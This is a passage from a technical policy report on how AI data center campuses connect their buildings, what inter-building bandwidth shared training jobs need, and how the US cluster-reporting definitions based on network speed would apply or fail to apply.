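The best candidate is the campus in Abilene, Texas, which the developer Crusoe built for Oracle and OpenAI. Crusoe (2025) says that its eight buildings will support hundreds of thousands of accelerators on "a single integrated network fabric". Oracle's *Introduction*, which explains its network design, describes the Abilene fabric as having two tiers, several parallel planes and no oversubscription. The campus is now probably complete. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, which tracks construction through satellite images and company statements, estimates that the last two buildings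 began operating around November 1, 2026. It estimates the whole site's power capacity at 824 MW and its computing capacity at the equivalent of about one million H100s.

Oracle uses "cluster" for something larger than a building. In its Zettascale10 product, which it was already deploying at Abilene when it announced it, a cluster has up to 800,000 accelerators in several data centers within a two-kilometer radius (Oracle, 2025). Two machines at opposite edges of that circle would be four kilometers apart, and the fiber between them would add at least 20 microseconds of delay. This is about three times as long as it takes to cross the whole fabric that Araujo and colleagues measured, so even a flat campus network is not quite equivalent to a network in one large hall.

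There is also some reason to doubt that all of Abilene is one flat fabric. The earlier two-tier network of 64-port switches had room for only 2,048 accelerators. Araujo and colleagues also start with 64 ports per switch, but split each 800 Gbit/s port into eight. Each switch then has 512 slower ports, and the network can hold

512 leaves × 256 accelerators = 131,072 accelerators,

spread over eight planes of 100 Gbit/s. Oracle gives the example of a network card with four planes of 200 Gbit/s. With the same switches, the limit would fall to 32,768. Epoch AI's estimate for the first Abilene building is about 50,000 accelerators, which would mean around 400,000 for all eight buildings if the others are similar.

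Oracle could exceed these limits by using newer switches with more ports, or by giving each accelerator in a server its own rail. It could also have built several large fabrics and joined them. Araujo and colleagues mention that they extended their addressing scheme to send data between clusters, but they don't give the capacity. An earlier description of Abilene, in Converge Digest's *1.2GW AI Campus in Abilene Moves to Phase Two*, is also ambiguous, because up to 50,000 units "per building on a unified network fabric" could mean one fabric for the campus or one for each building.

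The operators' statements are still good evidence that large jobs can span multiple buildings. OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) confirms that Abilene uses MRC, and Araujo and colleagues report a training job on 75,000 accelerators. They don't name the site, but a job of that size would not fit in one Abilene building. To establish that the campus network is flat, one would need to know the number of links between buildings, not just that a press release uses the word "single".

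#### Joined campuses

In a joined campus, each building has its own complete fabric, and a smaller set of links connects the fabrics. The signs of this design are a separate layer of switches or routers between buildings and an oversubscription ratio well above 1:1 in that layer. Engineers running a large job on such a campus try to keep the heaviest traffic inside each building.

Meta's Prometheus cluster in New Albany, Ohio, is the clearest example, because Meta has published how much bandwidth drops between buildings. *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes a super spine, which Meta calls backend aggregation. In one design, five data center buildings connect to it, each through a dedicated group of switches. Typical oversubscription between a building's fabric and the super spine is about 4.5:1, and one of Meta's example designs has 4.98:1. At 4.5:1, accelerators with 400 Gbit/s each would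 get about 89 Gbit/s each if all of them sent data out of the building at once. The building's external links would still have far more capacity than an ordinary office or cloud building would need.

Meta also uses backend aggregation between regions, with 16 to 48 Pbit/s for each pair of regions. The lower figure equals the entire scale-out bandwidth of the example hall. At 25.6 Tbit/s per fiber pair, the connection would need 625 to 1,875 fiber pairs. Meta chose switches with deep buffers for these longer links, and it encrypts the traffic. Fierce Network's *To Meta, data centers are the new consumer electronics* reports that the company intends to run AI across regions hundreds of kilometers apart.

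Meta calls all of Prometheus "our AI cluster" and expects it to reach one gigawatt. It says the network connects "tens of thousands of GPUs", which is surprisingly few, since Epoch AI's figures for Abilene suggest that a gigawatt could power several hundred thousand current accelerators. "Tens of thousands" may refer to one part of the system or may just be loose writing, and a regulator who had only that page could not tell which.

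Microsoft's Fairwater sites are also connected, but much more loosely. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) says that each Fairwater data center runs "a single, coherent cluster" of NVIDIA accelerators on a flat, two-tier network, with 800 Gbit/s between accelerators. Microsoft designed the network to hold hundreds of thousands of accelerators. The main building has two stories so that racks can also sit above one another, which allows shorter cables between them. Microsoft uses "cluster" here for one data center, while Oracle uses it for a campus and Meta for a group of buildings.

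A second Fairwater data center is going up near the one outside Atlanta. Guthrie told Patel in an interview, in *Satya Nadella*, that both will be on the same "one petabit network", so that Microsoft can link them "at a very high rate". Suppose this means 1 Pbit/s between the two, and that each has 200,000 accelerators with 800 Gbit/s apiece. The accelerators in one data center could then send 160 Pbit/s into their own fabric but only 1 Pbit/s to the other data center, or 5 Gbit/s each. That ratio is 160:1, compared with Meta's 4.5:1. If Guthrie meant something else by "one petabit", the ratio could be quite different, but the bandwidth between the two data centers would have to be much higher to make them a flat campus.

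The AI WAN then connects Atlanta to the Fairwater sites in Wisconsin, more than 1,000 kilometers away. Guthrie put its capacity at 400 Tbit/s, though it may have grown since. Divided among 200,000 accelerators, that would be 2 Gbit/s each. The fiber alone would add at least 5 milliseconds of delay in each direction.

Despite these ratios, Microsoft wants the sites to work on the same jobs. In Patel's interview, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, described running one training job across the Atlanta campus and the Wisconsin data center. Google has already trained models across several sites. *Multicluster training* describes how it trained an early version of Gemini this way. Each group of 4,096 TPUs held a complete copy of the model, so only the results had to travel between groups. A joined campus can support a single large job if its engineers divide the work to suit the network.

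The main difficulty with this category is that it covers a wide range of bandwidths. Prometheus and the Atlanta campus both have separate fabrics with reduced capacity between those fabrics, but Prometheus gives each accelerator about 18 times as much bandwidth to the next building as Atlanta does, even though its accelerators have only half as much scale-out bandwidth. A rule that treats all joined campuses alike would ignore that difference, while one that divides them needs a numerical threshold, and the equipment itself gives no basis for choosing one.

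#### Fence-only campuses

The buildings on a fence-only campus share land, power or an owner, but each accelerator scale-out fabric stays within one building. Only general traffic, such as customer requests, file transfers and monitoring data, passes between buildings. Many conventional cloud campuses work this way. A Microsoft manager says in *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that a traditional data center runs millions of separate applications for many customers. Most of those applications don't need a fast connection to an accelerator in another building.

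The ordinary network can be fast. Microsoft's *Azure networking updates on security, reliability, and high availability* puts the capacity of the company's general wide-area network at more than 4 Pbit/s, ten times Guthrie's figure for the AI WAN. Backbone links commonly run at 400 or 800 Gbit/s. Link speed and total capacity are therefore not enough to show that a campus is fence-only. Better evidence is which network cards the links ultimately serve, how much capacity is available to the accelerators, and whether the operator ever schedules one job across the buildings.

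Elon Musk's company xAI built the Colossus data centers around Memphis, but their locations on a map reveal little about how they are connected. Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) of the research firm SemiAnalysis, in *xAI's Colossus 2*, described Colossus 1 as the largest "single-coherent cluster" in operation at the time, with roughly 200,000 H100-generation accelerators and 30,000 newer ones using about 300 MW. The term comes from outside analysts, and a coherent cluster at one site does not show whether that site is connected to the next.

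Baxtel's *xAI*, a page in a directory of data centers, puts Colossus 1 about eight miles (13 kilometers) from a Colossus 2 building. A signal takes roughly 65 microseconds to travel that far through fiber. The distance is well within the range over which Meta joins its clusters, so xAI could connect the two sites. But Baxtel also reports that Anthropic has leased all of Colossus 1, with 220,000 accelerators. Two competing AI companies have little reason to share a training fabric, so their sites would most naturally count as separate even if fast general-purpose links connected them.

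Another xAI building, which the company calls MACROHARDRR, is about half a mile from the Colossus 2 building. Fiber over that distance adds less than five microseconds of latency, so the two buildings could be part of a flat campus, a joined campus or a fence-only one. Which one it is depends on whether their accelerators share a scale-out fabric and, if not, how many links connect the two fabrics.

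A fence-only campus can also become a joined one. Meta had to empty buildings and dig trenches to combine five data centers, and anyone watching the site could have seen the work. Where the ducts between two buildings already contain enough spare fiber, an operator may only need to install new optics and routers, which requires no construction outside. Microsoft built part of its AI WAN from fiber it already owned.

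## How much bandwidth a shared training job needs

Two buildings can train one model together if the links between them carry the job's traffic without making the accelerators wait too long. For two halls of 40,000 H100s and a model with a trillion parameters, that takes roughly 1 to 10 terabits per second (Tbit/s) in total. The scale-out fabric in each hall can carry 16,000 Tbit/s, more than a thousand times as much. The links need so much less bandwidth because engineers can keep most of the traffic within each building.

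A model's *parameters* are the numbers that training adjusts. In each training step, the accelerators process a *batch* of text, divided into word fragments called *tokens*. They run a forward pass through the model, then work backward to find the *gradient*, which contains one number for each parameter, showing how to change that parameter.

### Four ways to divide the work

Engineers divide a training job in four main ways, and large jobs usually combine several of them.

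*Data parallelism* gives each group of accelerators a complete copy of the model, called a replica, and a different share of the batch. The replicas add up their gradients once per step so that they all make the same update.

The other three ways split up the model itself. A model is a stack of layers, and each token passes through them in order. *Pipeline parallelism* gives each group several consecutive layers, and the group sends its results to the group that holds the next layers. *Tensor parallelism* splits the arithmetic inside a layer across accelerators, which have to combine their partial results before starting the next layer. *Expert parallelism* is for mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many separate blocks called experts. Each token uses only a few experts, but they may be on different accelerators, so the token's data has to be sent to them and back at every layer.

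| Parallelism | What accelerators send | How often | Usual network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Gradients | Once per step | Scale-out or scale-across |
| Pipeline | Results at the boundary between two groups of layers | Once per small portion of the batch, in each pass | Scale-out, sometimes scale-across |
| Tensor | Partial results within a layer | At every layer, in each pass | Scale-up |
| Expert | Tokens, to the experts and back | At every layer, in each pass | Scale-up, sometimes scale-out |

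*CrossPipe* (Chen, Kubicek and colleagues, 2025) concludes that only data and pipeline parallelism are practical between data centers. Other types of parallelism communicate at every layer, so they can't tolerate long delays or limited bandwidth.

Marin 535B, an openly developed mixture-of-experts model, shows how large the difference is. *Expert parallelism at hero scale* (Wojdyla, 2026) gives the bandwidth of the model's accelerators as 7,200 Gbit/s within a rack and 400 Gbit/s between racks. The model has 535 billion parameters but uses only about 23 billion for any one token. Each token travels to its experts as 3,072 two-byte numbers, or 6,144 bytes. The model has 48 layers and processes 46.1 million tokens per step (Dial, 2026, *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*).

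Suppose that engineers split the experts in every layer evenly between two buildings. Each token uses eight experts, so nearly every token would need at least one in the other building. Even if the software sent each token across only once per layer and returned a single combined result, the traffic in each direction would be

46.1 million tokens × 48 layers × 2 passes × 6,144 bytes ≈ 27 terabytes per step.

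The gradients for the same model, at two bytes each, total 1.07 terabytes. Splitting the experts between buildings would therefore require about 25 times as much bandwidth as giving each building its own replica.

A whole replica can fit in a small space. Wojdyla calculates that the 535-billion-parameter model needs almost 8 tebibytes of memory for its parameters, gradients and related data, while one rack with 64 working accelerators has 11.6 tebibytes. The rest of the training computation also needs memory, but a building can easily hold many replicas of a model this size.

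### Two buildings and one model

If each building holds at least one complete replica, the buildings can exchange sums of gradients instead of each replica's gradients separately. NVIDIA describes a three-stage method in which accelerators sum the gradients inside each data center, exchange the sums between data centers, and then distribute the result inside each one. A sum of a hundred gradients is the same size as one gradient, so adding replicas to a building doesn't increase the traffic between buildings.

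Let P be the number of parameters, b the number of bytes per gradient value and T the length of a step in seconds. Each building sends 8Pb bits per step and receives the same amount, so the required rate in each direction is

R = 8Pb ÷ T bits per second.

With a trillion parameters, two bytes per value and a step of 20 seconds, each building sends 16 terabits per step, so the rate R is 800 Gbit/s. That is the total over all links between the buildings, and one modern link could carry it.

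The 800 Gbit/s figure assumes that the transfer can take the entire step while the accelerators keep computing. If the accelerators had to stop during the transfer, and the operator wanted to limit the pause to 2 seconds, the links would need 8 Tbit/s.

Most real jobs fall between these two cases. The accelerators can send part of the gradient while they are still computing the rest, but they have nothing to send until the backward pass begins. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) simulates ordinary data parallelism across two sites, and its bandwidth figures are consistent with transfers overlapping about two-thirds of the computation. In the example, that overlap lasts 13.3 seconds, so finishing the whole transfer within it requires 1.2 Tbit/s.

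The table gives the resulting step time for the two halls together. One hall alone would need 40 seconds to process the same batch.

| Total bandwidth each way | Transfer time | Step with full overlap | Step with two-thirds overlap | Step with no overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 Gbit/s | 40 s | 40 s | 47 s | 60 s |
| 800 Gbit/s | 20 s | 20 s | 27 s | 40 s |
| 1.2 Tbit/s | 13.3 s | 20 s | 20 s | 33 s |
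| 8 Tbit/s | 2 s | 20 s | 20 s | 22 s |

At 400 Gbit/s, the two halls take 40 seconds per step even if communication fully overlaps with computation. One hall alone would take as long, so the second adds no speed. The operator could double the batch so that the halls exchange gradients half as often per token, but beyond a certain batch size, the model learns less from each token.

Each building needs somewhat more bandwidth as the number of buildings grows. If D buildings pass their sums around a ring, each one has to send 2(D − 1) ÷ D times as much data as in the two-building case. That is 1.5 times as much for four buildings, and always less than twice as much.

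R is an average, calculated on the assumption that traffic flows smoothly. *Avoiding Cross-Datacenter Collective Congestion via Disaggregated Buffering* (2026) points out that a large job runs several exchanges at once, which can collide on oversubscribed links between sites. An operator would therefore want some spare capacity.

### Checking the assumptions

A trillion parameters is a realistic model size. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes training a mixture-of-experts model of about that size on shared public computers. Meta's *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on a model with "several trillion parameters", using about 98,000 H100s in four buildings.

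Two bytes per value is common, but some developers keep gradients at four bytes for accuracy, which doubles R. Compression can reduce R.

The length of a step varies more. Salpekar and colleagues report about 20 seconds. We can estimate Marin's from the run's dates. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, wrote on September 3 that the run had begun a couple of weeks earlier, and Dial reports that it finished on November 5 after 18 trillion tokens. At 46.1 million tokens per step, that is about 390,000 steps in roughly 77 days, or 17 seconds each. The formula then gives about 0.5 Tbit/s for two buildings.

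Meta's older Llama 3.1 405B had much shorter training steps. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses a step time of 6.2 seconds and calculates a rate of 131 GB/s in each direction, or about 1.05 Tbit/s. This is more than the trillion-parameter example needs with full overlap, although Llama 3.1 405B is less than half the size.

The assumption about overlap has some support too. NVIDIA reports that a 671-billion-parameter model kept 98.5% of its training speed per accelerator when the job expanded from 256 to 1,024 accelerators, because gradient traffic overlapped with computation. But each accelerator had 800 Gbit/s of scale-out bandwidth, far more than it would typically have between buildings.

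### Bandwidth relative to computing power

The length of a step depends on how fast the accelerators compute, so a more powerful pair of halls needs more bandwidth between them. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token. If a batch has B tokens and the two halls together perform C operations per second, then

T = 6PB ÷ C, and therefore R = 8Pb ÷ T = 4bC ÷ 3B.

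The required bandwidth depends on the computing power on the two sides of the connection, the batch size and the number of bytes per value. The number of parameters cancels out, because a larger model has more gradients to send but each step takes longer by the same factor.

Salpekar and colleagues measured about 450 trillion operations per second per H100, which would give the 80,000 accelerators in two halls a combined rate of 3.6 × 10^19. At that rate, a 20-second step for a trillion-parameter model would process a batch of 120 million tokens, much larger than the batches of Marin (46.1 million) and Llama 3.1 405B (16 million). The two halls would need 2.1 Tbit/s with Marin's batch size and 6 Tbit/s with Llama's, assuming full overlap.

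Now take two groups of only 400 H100s each. With Llama's batch size, they would need 60 Gbit/s instead of 6 Tbit/s. A single link slightly faster than 100 Gbit/s would be plenty for the small groups but would carry less than 2% of what the large halls need. A test of link speed, like the one in the 2023 order, would treat both pairs the same way. (Smaller clusters often use smaller batches, which would narrow the gap.)

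Mixture-of-experts models need more bandwidth for the same computing power because every parameter has a gradient to send, but only the active ones add to the arithmetic for each token. The formula therefore has to include the ratio of total to active parameters, which for Marin is 535 ÷ 23, or about 23. A law could limit bandwidth per unit of computing power, but its drafters would have to base the limit on a particular batch size and type of model.

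### Measuring the cut

The relevant bandwidth is therefore the cut bandwidth. To define it formally, we treat the network as a graph and write w(u, v) for the rate at which point u can send data directly to point v. If X is the set of machines and switches on one side of the boundary, then

W(X) = Σ w(u, v), summed over every u in X and every v outside X.

The choice of boundary matters because there are switches and routers between the buildings. Suppose hall A connects to router 1 through four 800 Gbit/s links, and hall B connects to router 2 in the same way. Two 800 Gbit/s links join the routers, and a separate 400 Gbit/s link runs directly between the halls.

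| Where the boundary runs | Links that cross it | Cut bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| Between hall A and router 1 | 4 × 800 + 400 | 3,600 Gbit/s |
| Between the two routers | 2 × 800 + 400 | 2,000 Gbit/s |
| Between router 2 and hall B | 4 × 800 + 400 | 3,600 Gbit/s |

The smallest cut is the one to use because its capacity equals the most data per second that hall A can send to hall B over all paths together, by the max-flow min-cut theorem in graph theory. Here that is 2,000 Gbit/s. An inspector who counted only the ports on hall A would get 3,600 Gbit/s, and one who used only the fastest single link would get 800 Gbit/s.

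At 2,000 Gbit/s, the 16 terabits of gradients take 8 seconds to cross. That fits within the 13.3 seconds of overlap, so the two halls could train the trillion-parameter model together at nearly full speed. The theorem assumes that the software can spread its traffic over every path. If the direct link served only storage, the accelerators might have only 1,600 Gbit/s, which would still be enough.

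The hundred 80 Gbit/s links in the earlier comparison have more total bandwidth across the cut than the single 400 Gbit/s link. In this example, two halls joined by the single link train no faster than one hall, while the hundred slower links let them exchange all the gradients in 2 seconds.

Cut bandwidth measures only what two groups of machines could do together, and many operators will have far more than a shared job requires. In the four-building cluster that Salpekar and colleagues describe, the links between buildings are oversubscribed 2.8:1. If each H100 has 400 Gbit/s of scale-out bandwidth, a building with a quarter of the 98,000 accelerators can send about 3.5 petabits per second to the others. Exchanging the gradients of a model with a few trillion parameters takes only a few terabits per second on average. The operator may want the extra capacity for bursts, other kinds of parallelism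 or freedom in placing jobs, but a regulator can't infer from the cables alone that every job spans the buildings.

### Measured slowdowns

The clearest measurement comes from NVIDIA, which trained a 340-billion-parameter model on 3,072 accelerators, first in one data center near Chicago and then split evenly between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia. The sites are about 1,000 kilometers apart, and a signal's round trip took 21 milliseconds. The split job kept over 96% of the single-site throughput, with accelerators reaching 49% of their theoretical maximum speed, compared with 51% at one site.

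NVIDIA's result is good evidence that distance alone doesn't prevent joint training. A delay of 21 milliseconds matters little when the sites exchange gradients only once every several seconds. But NVIDIA didn't publish the capacity of the link, so the result doesn't show how much bandwidth the job needed. Each site also had only 1,536 accelerators, while a hall of 40,000 has 26 times as many.

Meta's test was much larger, but it did not include a single-building run for comparison. Salpekar and colleagues divided the 98,000 H100s into 12 replicas of 8,192 and kept each replica inside one building. Latency between buildings was 30 times as high as within a rack, so the replicas exchanged only gradients across buildings, since that step tolerates delay. The accelerators ran at about 45% of their theoretical maximum, close to NVIDIA's figure. Hardware failures were a bigger problem than the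 network. With about one failure every 18 minutes and a 10-minute restart, a conventional job would spend only 44% of its time training. Letting the healthy replicas continue during repairs raised the estimate to 80%.

Chen and colleagues studied pipeline parallelism, in which each site holds half the model's layers. In a simulation of Llama 3 405B across two data centers, training over a 512 Gbit/s link took 1.3 times as long as at an ideal single site. Changing the latency from 4 to 128 milliseconds had little effect, because each pipeline stage took about 109 milliseconds to process its share of the data. Bandwidth mattered much more. At 32 Gbit/s, pipeline parallelism was up to three times as fast as data parallelism, but the difference almost disappeared above 8 Tbit/s.

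They also ran smaller tests on real accelerators, adding artificial delays to imitate a second site. In the harshest case, equivalent to a link of about 105 Gbit/s with 76 milliseconds of latency, a standard schedule took 2.1 times as long as it did without delays. Their best schedule with the same memory took 1.7 times as long as the fastest schedule without delays. Doubling both the memory for intermediate results and the batch size reduced the slowdown to about 1.3 times. These tests suggest that engineers can partly compensate for a weak link by using more memory and a larger batch.

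*GeoPipe* (Zhang, 2025) reports a related experiment with Huawei accelerators in several data centers. The system overlapped computation with communication, which cut the share of time that accelerators sat idle by up to 79%. This doesn't mean that training became 79% faster.

As the link between two sites gets slower, the benefit of the second site shrinks gradually until the operator would do better to use one site alone. Where that happens depends on the job and on how well its engineers have adapted it. These results therefore don't point to one bandwidth at which two sites become a single cluster.

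### Training with fewer exchanges

Some methods need far less bandwidth because the sites exchange updates rarely. In DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, each site trains its own replica for many steps, then shares only the net change in its parameters. The *Decoupled* version divides the model into 24 fragments and exchanges one per step, and sites don't have to wait for each other. Google tested it on a 12-billion-parameter model with eight groups of accelerators spread across the United States. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports that the job ran about as fast as it did in one data center, while ordinary data parallelism over the same distances was more than 10 to 20 times slower. The team acknowledges that the comparison is somewhat contrived, because it reserved only the minimum bandwidth. In the simulation of a 5-billion-parameter model at two sites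 with one-second steps, the bandwidth needed to keep accelerators computing 90% of the time fell from 104 to 1.7 Gbit/s, or 0.43 Gbit/s with compressed updates. Models with up to 9 billion parameters performed about as well on benchmarks as conventionally trained ones. If the 60-fold saving also held for the trillion-parameter example, the two halls would need about 20 Gbit/s instead of 1.2 Tbit/s. That would be a serious problem for any test based on bandwidth, but the benchmark results only cover models far smaller than the one in the example.

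### Reinforcement learning and inference

The calculations so far apply to pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of existing text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training makes the behavior that led to good results more likely. Some accelerators generate the attempts, called rollouts, and others update the model. The accelerators that generate rollouts send back mostly text and scores, which are small. The largest transfer is in the other direction, when the accelerators that update the model send out its new parameters.

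*TensorHub* (2026) describes a system with trainers in one data center and rollout machines in another. When new parameters arrived over the slow link between sites, each receiving accelerator waited 7.8 seconds. The other rollout machines could then copy the parameters over the fast local network in 0.45 seconds, so the parameters had to cross between sites only once. The system could also avoid the longer wait by first storing the parameters on a separate machine in the second data center.

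A trillion parameters at two bytes each are again 16 terabits, but they travel in only one direction and can be sent much less often. If the trainers sent an update every five minutes, the traffic would average about 53 Gbit/s. Two halls with too little bandwidth to pretrain a model together could therefore still share a reinforcement learning job.

Running a finished model, called inference, needs the least bandwidth between buildings. A large model may still need a fast network inside the rack or pod that runs it, but only users' requests and the model's answers have to travel farther. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that 128 H100s running Llama 3.1 405B would take in at most about 85 kilobytes of text tokens per second, around 1.5 million times less than the gradient data they would exchange during training. For a hall of 40,000 H100s, that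 comes to about 0.2 Gbit/s. Images and video would need more.

The same estimate leads to a suggested limit of 1 megabit per second for each group of 128 accelerators, which would allow text inference but make joint training impractically slow. Loading Llama 3.1 405B at that speed would take about 75 days, so operators would need a way to lift the limit temporarily to load models, even in a building used only for inference.

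## The US test of machines "transitively connected" above a set speed

The bandwidth a shared job needs depends on the job, so any legal cutoff is partly arbitrary. In the US, Executive Order 14110 set the cutoff at 100 Gbit/s, and a rule that the Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 would set it at 300 Gbit/s. Neither is in force, but most of their difficulties would arise in any law that defines a cluster by the speed of its network.

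### Two versions of the clause

The order, as printed in the Federal Register, covers a cluster if it has "a set of machines physically co-located in a single datacenter", "transitively connected by ...", and with a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second for training AI. The proposed rule, also in the Federal Register, keeps most of this wording but drops the location requirement and raises the network speed threshold to 300 Gbit/s.

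| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Proposed rule (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Location | "A single datacenter" | No limit |
| Network | "Over 100 Gbit/s" | "Greater than 300 Gbit/s" |
| Capacity, operations per second | 10^20 | Greater than 10^20, "without sparsity" |
| What triggers a report | Acquiring, developing or possessing a cluster | Acquiring, developing or coming into possession of one, or planning to within six months |

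Sparsity is a shortcut in which a chip skips some multiplications by zero. Manufacturers often advertise the resulting higher speed, which for the H100 is about twice the ordinary one. If the higher speed counted, two halls of 40,000 H100s each would exceed the threshold, while at the ordinary speed it takes three. The proposal also specifies that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations. Counting them as one would halve the measured speed. The proposal doesn't specify the precision of the arithmetic, though, and an H100 is about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit.

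The department gave no reason for choosing 300 Gbit/s. Data center ports usually run at 100, 200, 400 or 800 Gbit/s, so for single links, raising the cutoff from the order's 100 Gbit/s mainly excludes those of 200 Gbit/s. The new cutoff is also better because it falls between two standard speeds, so it hardly matters whether a link must reach the cutoff or exceed it. Under the order this does matter, because a link of exactly 100 Gbit/s isn't "over" 100 and doesn't qualify. A summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, gives the cutoff as "300 Gbit/s or faster", which is slightly wrong but would rarely change a result.

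The proposal's introduction doesn't quite match the rule. In the introduction, the department wrote that it had included the order's technical conditions and asked for comments on updated ones, but the rule contains only the updated ones. The introduction also uses the term "networking" instead of "data center networking", which matters for links between sites.

The order also used the clause when it directed the department to propose rules under which cloud companies would report certain training runs by foreign customers. Until the department set its own criteria, those were runs of more than 10^26 operations on a cluster that met the same definition. The boundary of a cluster would have determined whether a training run was reportable, as well as whether a company had to report its hardware. A run spread over two data centers, neither large enough alone, would have been hard to fit into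 the definition.

### Legal status

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended its interim thresholds. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* calls the order "now-repealed". The proposal never became a binding rule, and AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, lists it as not enacted or finalized.

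The proposal's legal basis is section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial support for national defense. Section 705 lets the president demand reports to study the country's industrial base. The department already held that power under an earlier executive order, and in January 2024 it sent a mandatory survey to companies developing large models. A later administration could probably bring the clause back without a new statute, as long as the act remains in force.

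That condition was in some doubt this year. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) gave September 30, 2026 as the date the act would expire, with exceptions that do not include the power to demand reports. In August a bill to extend the act by five years was still pending, according to the Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. The act still seems to be in force, since EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026) reports that Trump invoked it on October 22.

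Under the proposal, a company that failed to report could have been fined up to $10,000, or those responsible could have been imprisoned for a year, according to Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting*. Companies would therefore have needed to know exactly which machines to count.

### The clause as an algorithm

Applied to the proposal's clause, the graph test described earlier has six steps:

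1. List every machine and its peak performance in operations per second.
2. Draw the graph of machines, switches and links, with each line marked with its speed.
3. Erase every line whose speed does not exceed the cutoff.
4. Pick a machine and mark everything reachable from it along the remaining lines. This is one group. Repeat with an unmarked machine until none is left.
5. Add up the peak performance of the machines in each group.
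6. Report each group whose total exceeds 10^20.

Graph theorists call these groups *connected components*. A program could find them in seconds, even on a campus with a million links, because it has to look at each dot and line only once or twice. Collecting an accurate list of the links is much harder.

The same test can be written as a formula. A chain of links is only as fast as its slowest link. Let w(e) be the speed of link e, and let s(u, v) be the speed of the fastest chain between machines u and v:

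s(u, v) = the maximum, over all chains from u to v, of the smallest w(e) in the chain.

With a cutoff of b, machines u and v belong to the same group when s(u, v) > b.

Raising the speed cutoff can only split groups of connected machines or leave them unchanged. An operator can't fall below the capacity threshold by adding links, because a new link may merge groups but never splits one. To avoid the threshold, the operator would have to remove links or slow them down.

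Both clauses refer to "a set of machines", which could mean any part of a connected group. This affects what a company must report, but not whether it must report, because the whole group always has the largest total. The order required the total computing power of each cluster. A company with 120,000 connected accelerators, each performing 10^15 operations per second, could argue that 101,000 of them are "a set" that meets the definition, and report only those. A better clause would specify the largest connected group.

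It is also unclear whether the connected machines must have the required capacity themselves or whether a larger "cluster" containing them can have it. In the second case, a company might have to report 120,000 accelerators of which only a few have fast links. The algorithm uses the more natural reading, that the same machines must meet both conditions.

Applying the order takes an extra step, because its machines have to be in one data center. An official could ignore every link that leaves the data center before looking for groups, or find the groups first and then divide each one by data center. If two halls in one data center connect only through a switch in another data center, the first method counts them as two clusters and the second counts them as one. The order's wording favors the second method, since it requires the machines to be in one data center but doesn't clearly require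 that of the switches between them.

### Three halls under both clauses

In the earlier three-hall example, rounding the H100's speed up to 10^15 operations per second gives each hall 4 × 10^19. Only all three together, with 1.2 × 10^20, exceed the threshold. Suppose that the network inside each hall passes the cutoff, and that halls A and B are connected in the same way as halls B and C. The order's column in the table assumes that the whole campus is a single data center.

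| Connection between neighboring halls | Order, each link separately | Proposal, each link separately | Proposal, links added together |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 clusters | 3 clusters | 3 clusters |
| One link of 200 Gbit/s | 1 cluster, report | 3 clusters | 3 clusters |
| Four links of 100 Gbit/s | 3 clusters | 3 clusters | 1 cluster, report |
| One link of 400 Gbit/s | 1 cluster, report | 1 cluster, report | 1 cluster, report |

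If each hall is its own data center, the order treats the three as separate clusters, however they are linked. The order doesn't define "datacenter", so the company and the department could disagree about whether each hall counts as one.

Four 100 Gbit/s links carry as much data as one 400 Gbit/s link, but they count as connecting the halls only if the law adds their speeds together. A common type of 400 Gbit/s optic sends four 100 Gbit/s streams over four pairs of fibers, and many switches let an operator run such a port as four separate 100 Gbit/s ports. With suitable equipment at both ends, the operator could move from the last row of the table to the row above it by changing a setting.

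Neither connection has enough cut bandwidth to speed up training of the trillion-parameter model from the earlier example. The proposal would still require the company to report all three halls as a single cluster if one 400 Gbit/s link joined each pair of neighboring halls.

Newer chips make the links between buildings less important to whether a company passes this threshold. By NVIDIA's figure for the Vera Rubin rack, 348 racks (about 25,000 accelerators) exceed 10^20 operations per second. A company with that many in each of three buildings would have to report even if it didn't connect the buildings. The links would affect only whether it reported one cluster or three.

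### What the proposal leaves undefined

The proposal defines a dozen terms, including "model weights" and "United States", but not "machine" or "data center networking". It defines a large-scale computing cluster as "a cluster of computing hardware" that meets the thresholds, which is circular.

The missing definitions matter a great deal in the case of four 100 Gbit/s links between neighboring halls. Suppose each hall has 5,000 servers with eight accelerators each, and every accelerator has its own 400 Gbit/s port connected to a switch.

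| Reading of the clause | Clusters | Largest cluster, operations per second | Report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only direct cables between servers count | 15,000 | 8 × 10^15 | No |
| Paths through switches count, each link separately | 3 | 4 × 10^19 | No |
| Paths through switches count, with parallel links added together | 1 | 1.2 × 10^20 | Yes |
| Ports count at their maximum speed, and the four links share one 400 Gbit/s port at each end | 1 | 1.2 × 10^20 | Yes |

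#### Machines

"Machine" most naturally means a server, but a company could argue that it means a single accelerator or an NVL72 rack. The definition matters if the cutoff applies to a machine's total network rate. With a 200 Gbit/s port for each accelerator, a server of eight would have 1,600 Gbit/s and exceed the proposal's cutoff, while a single accelerator would fall below it. The hall's 40,000 accelerators would therefore be one cluster if machines are servers, but 5,000 clusters of eight if machines are accelerators, or 40,000 clusters of one if NVLink also doesn't count as data center networking.

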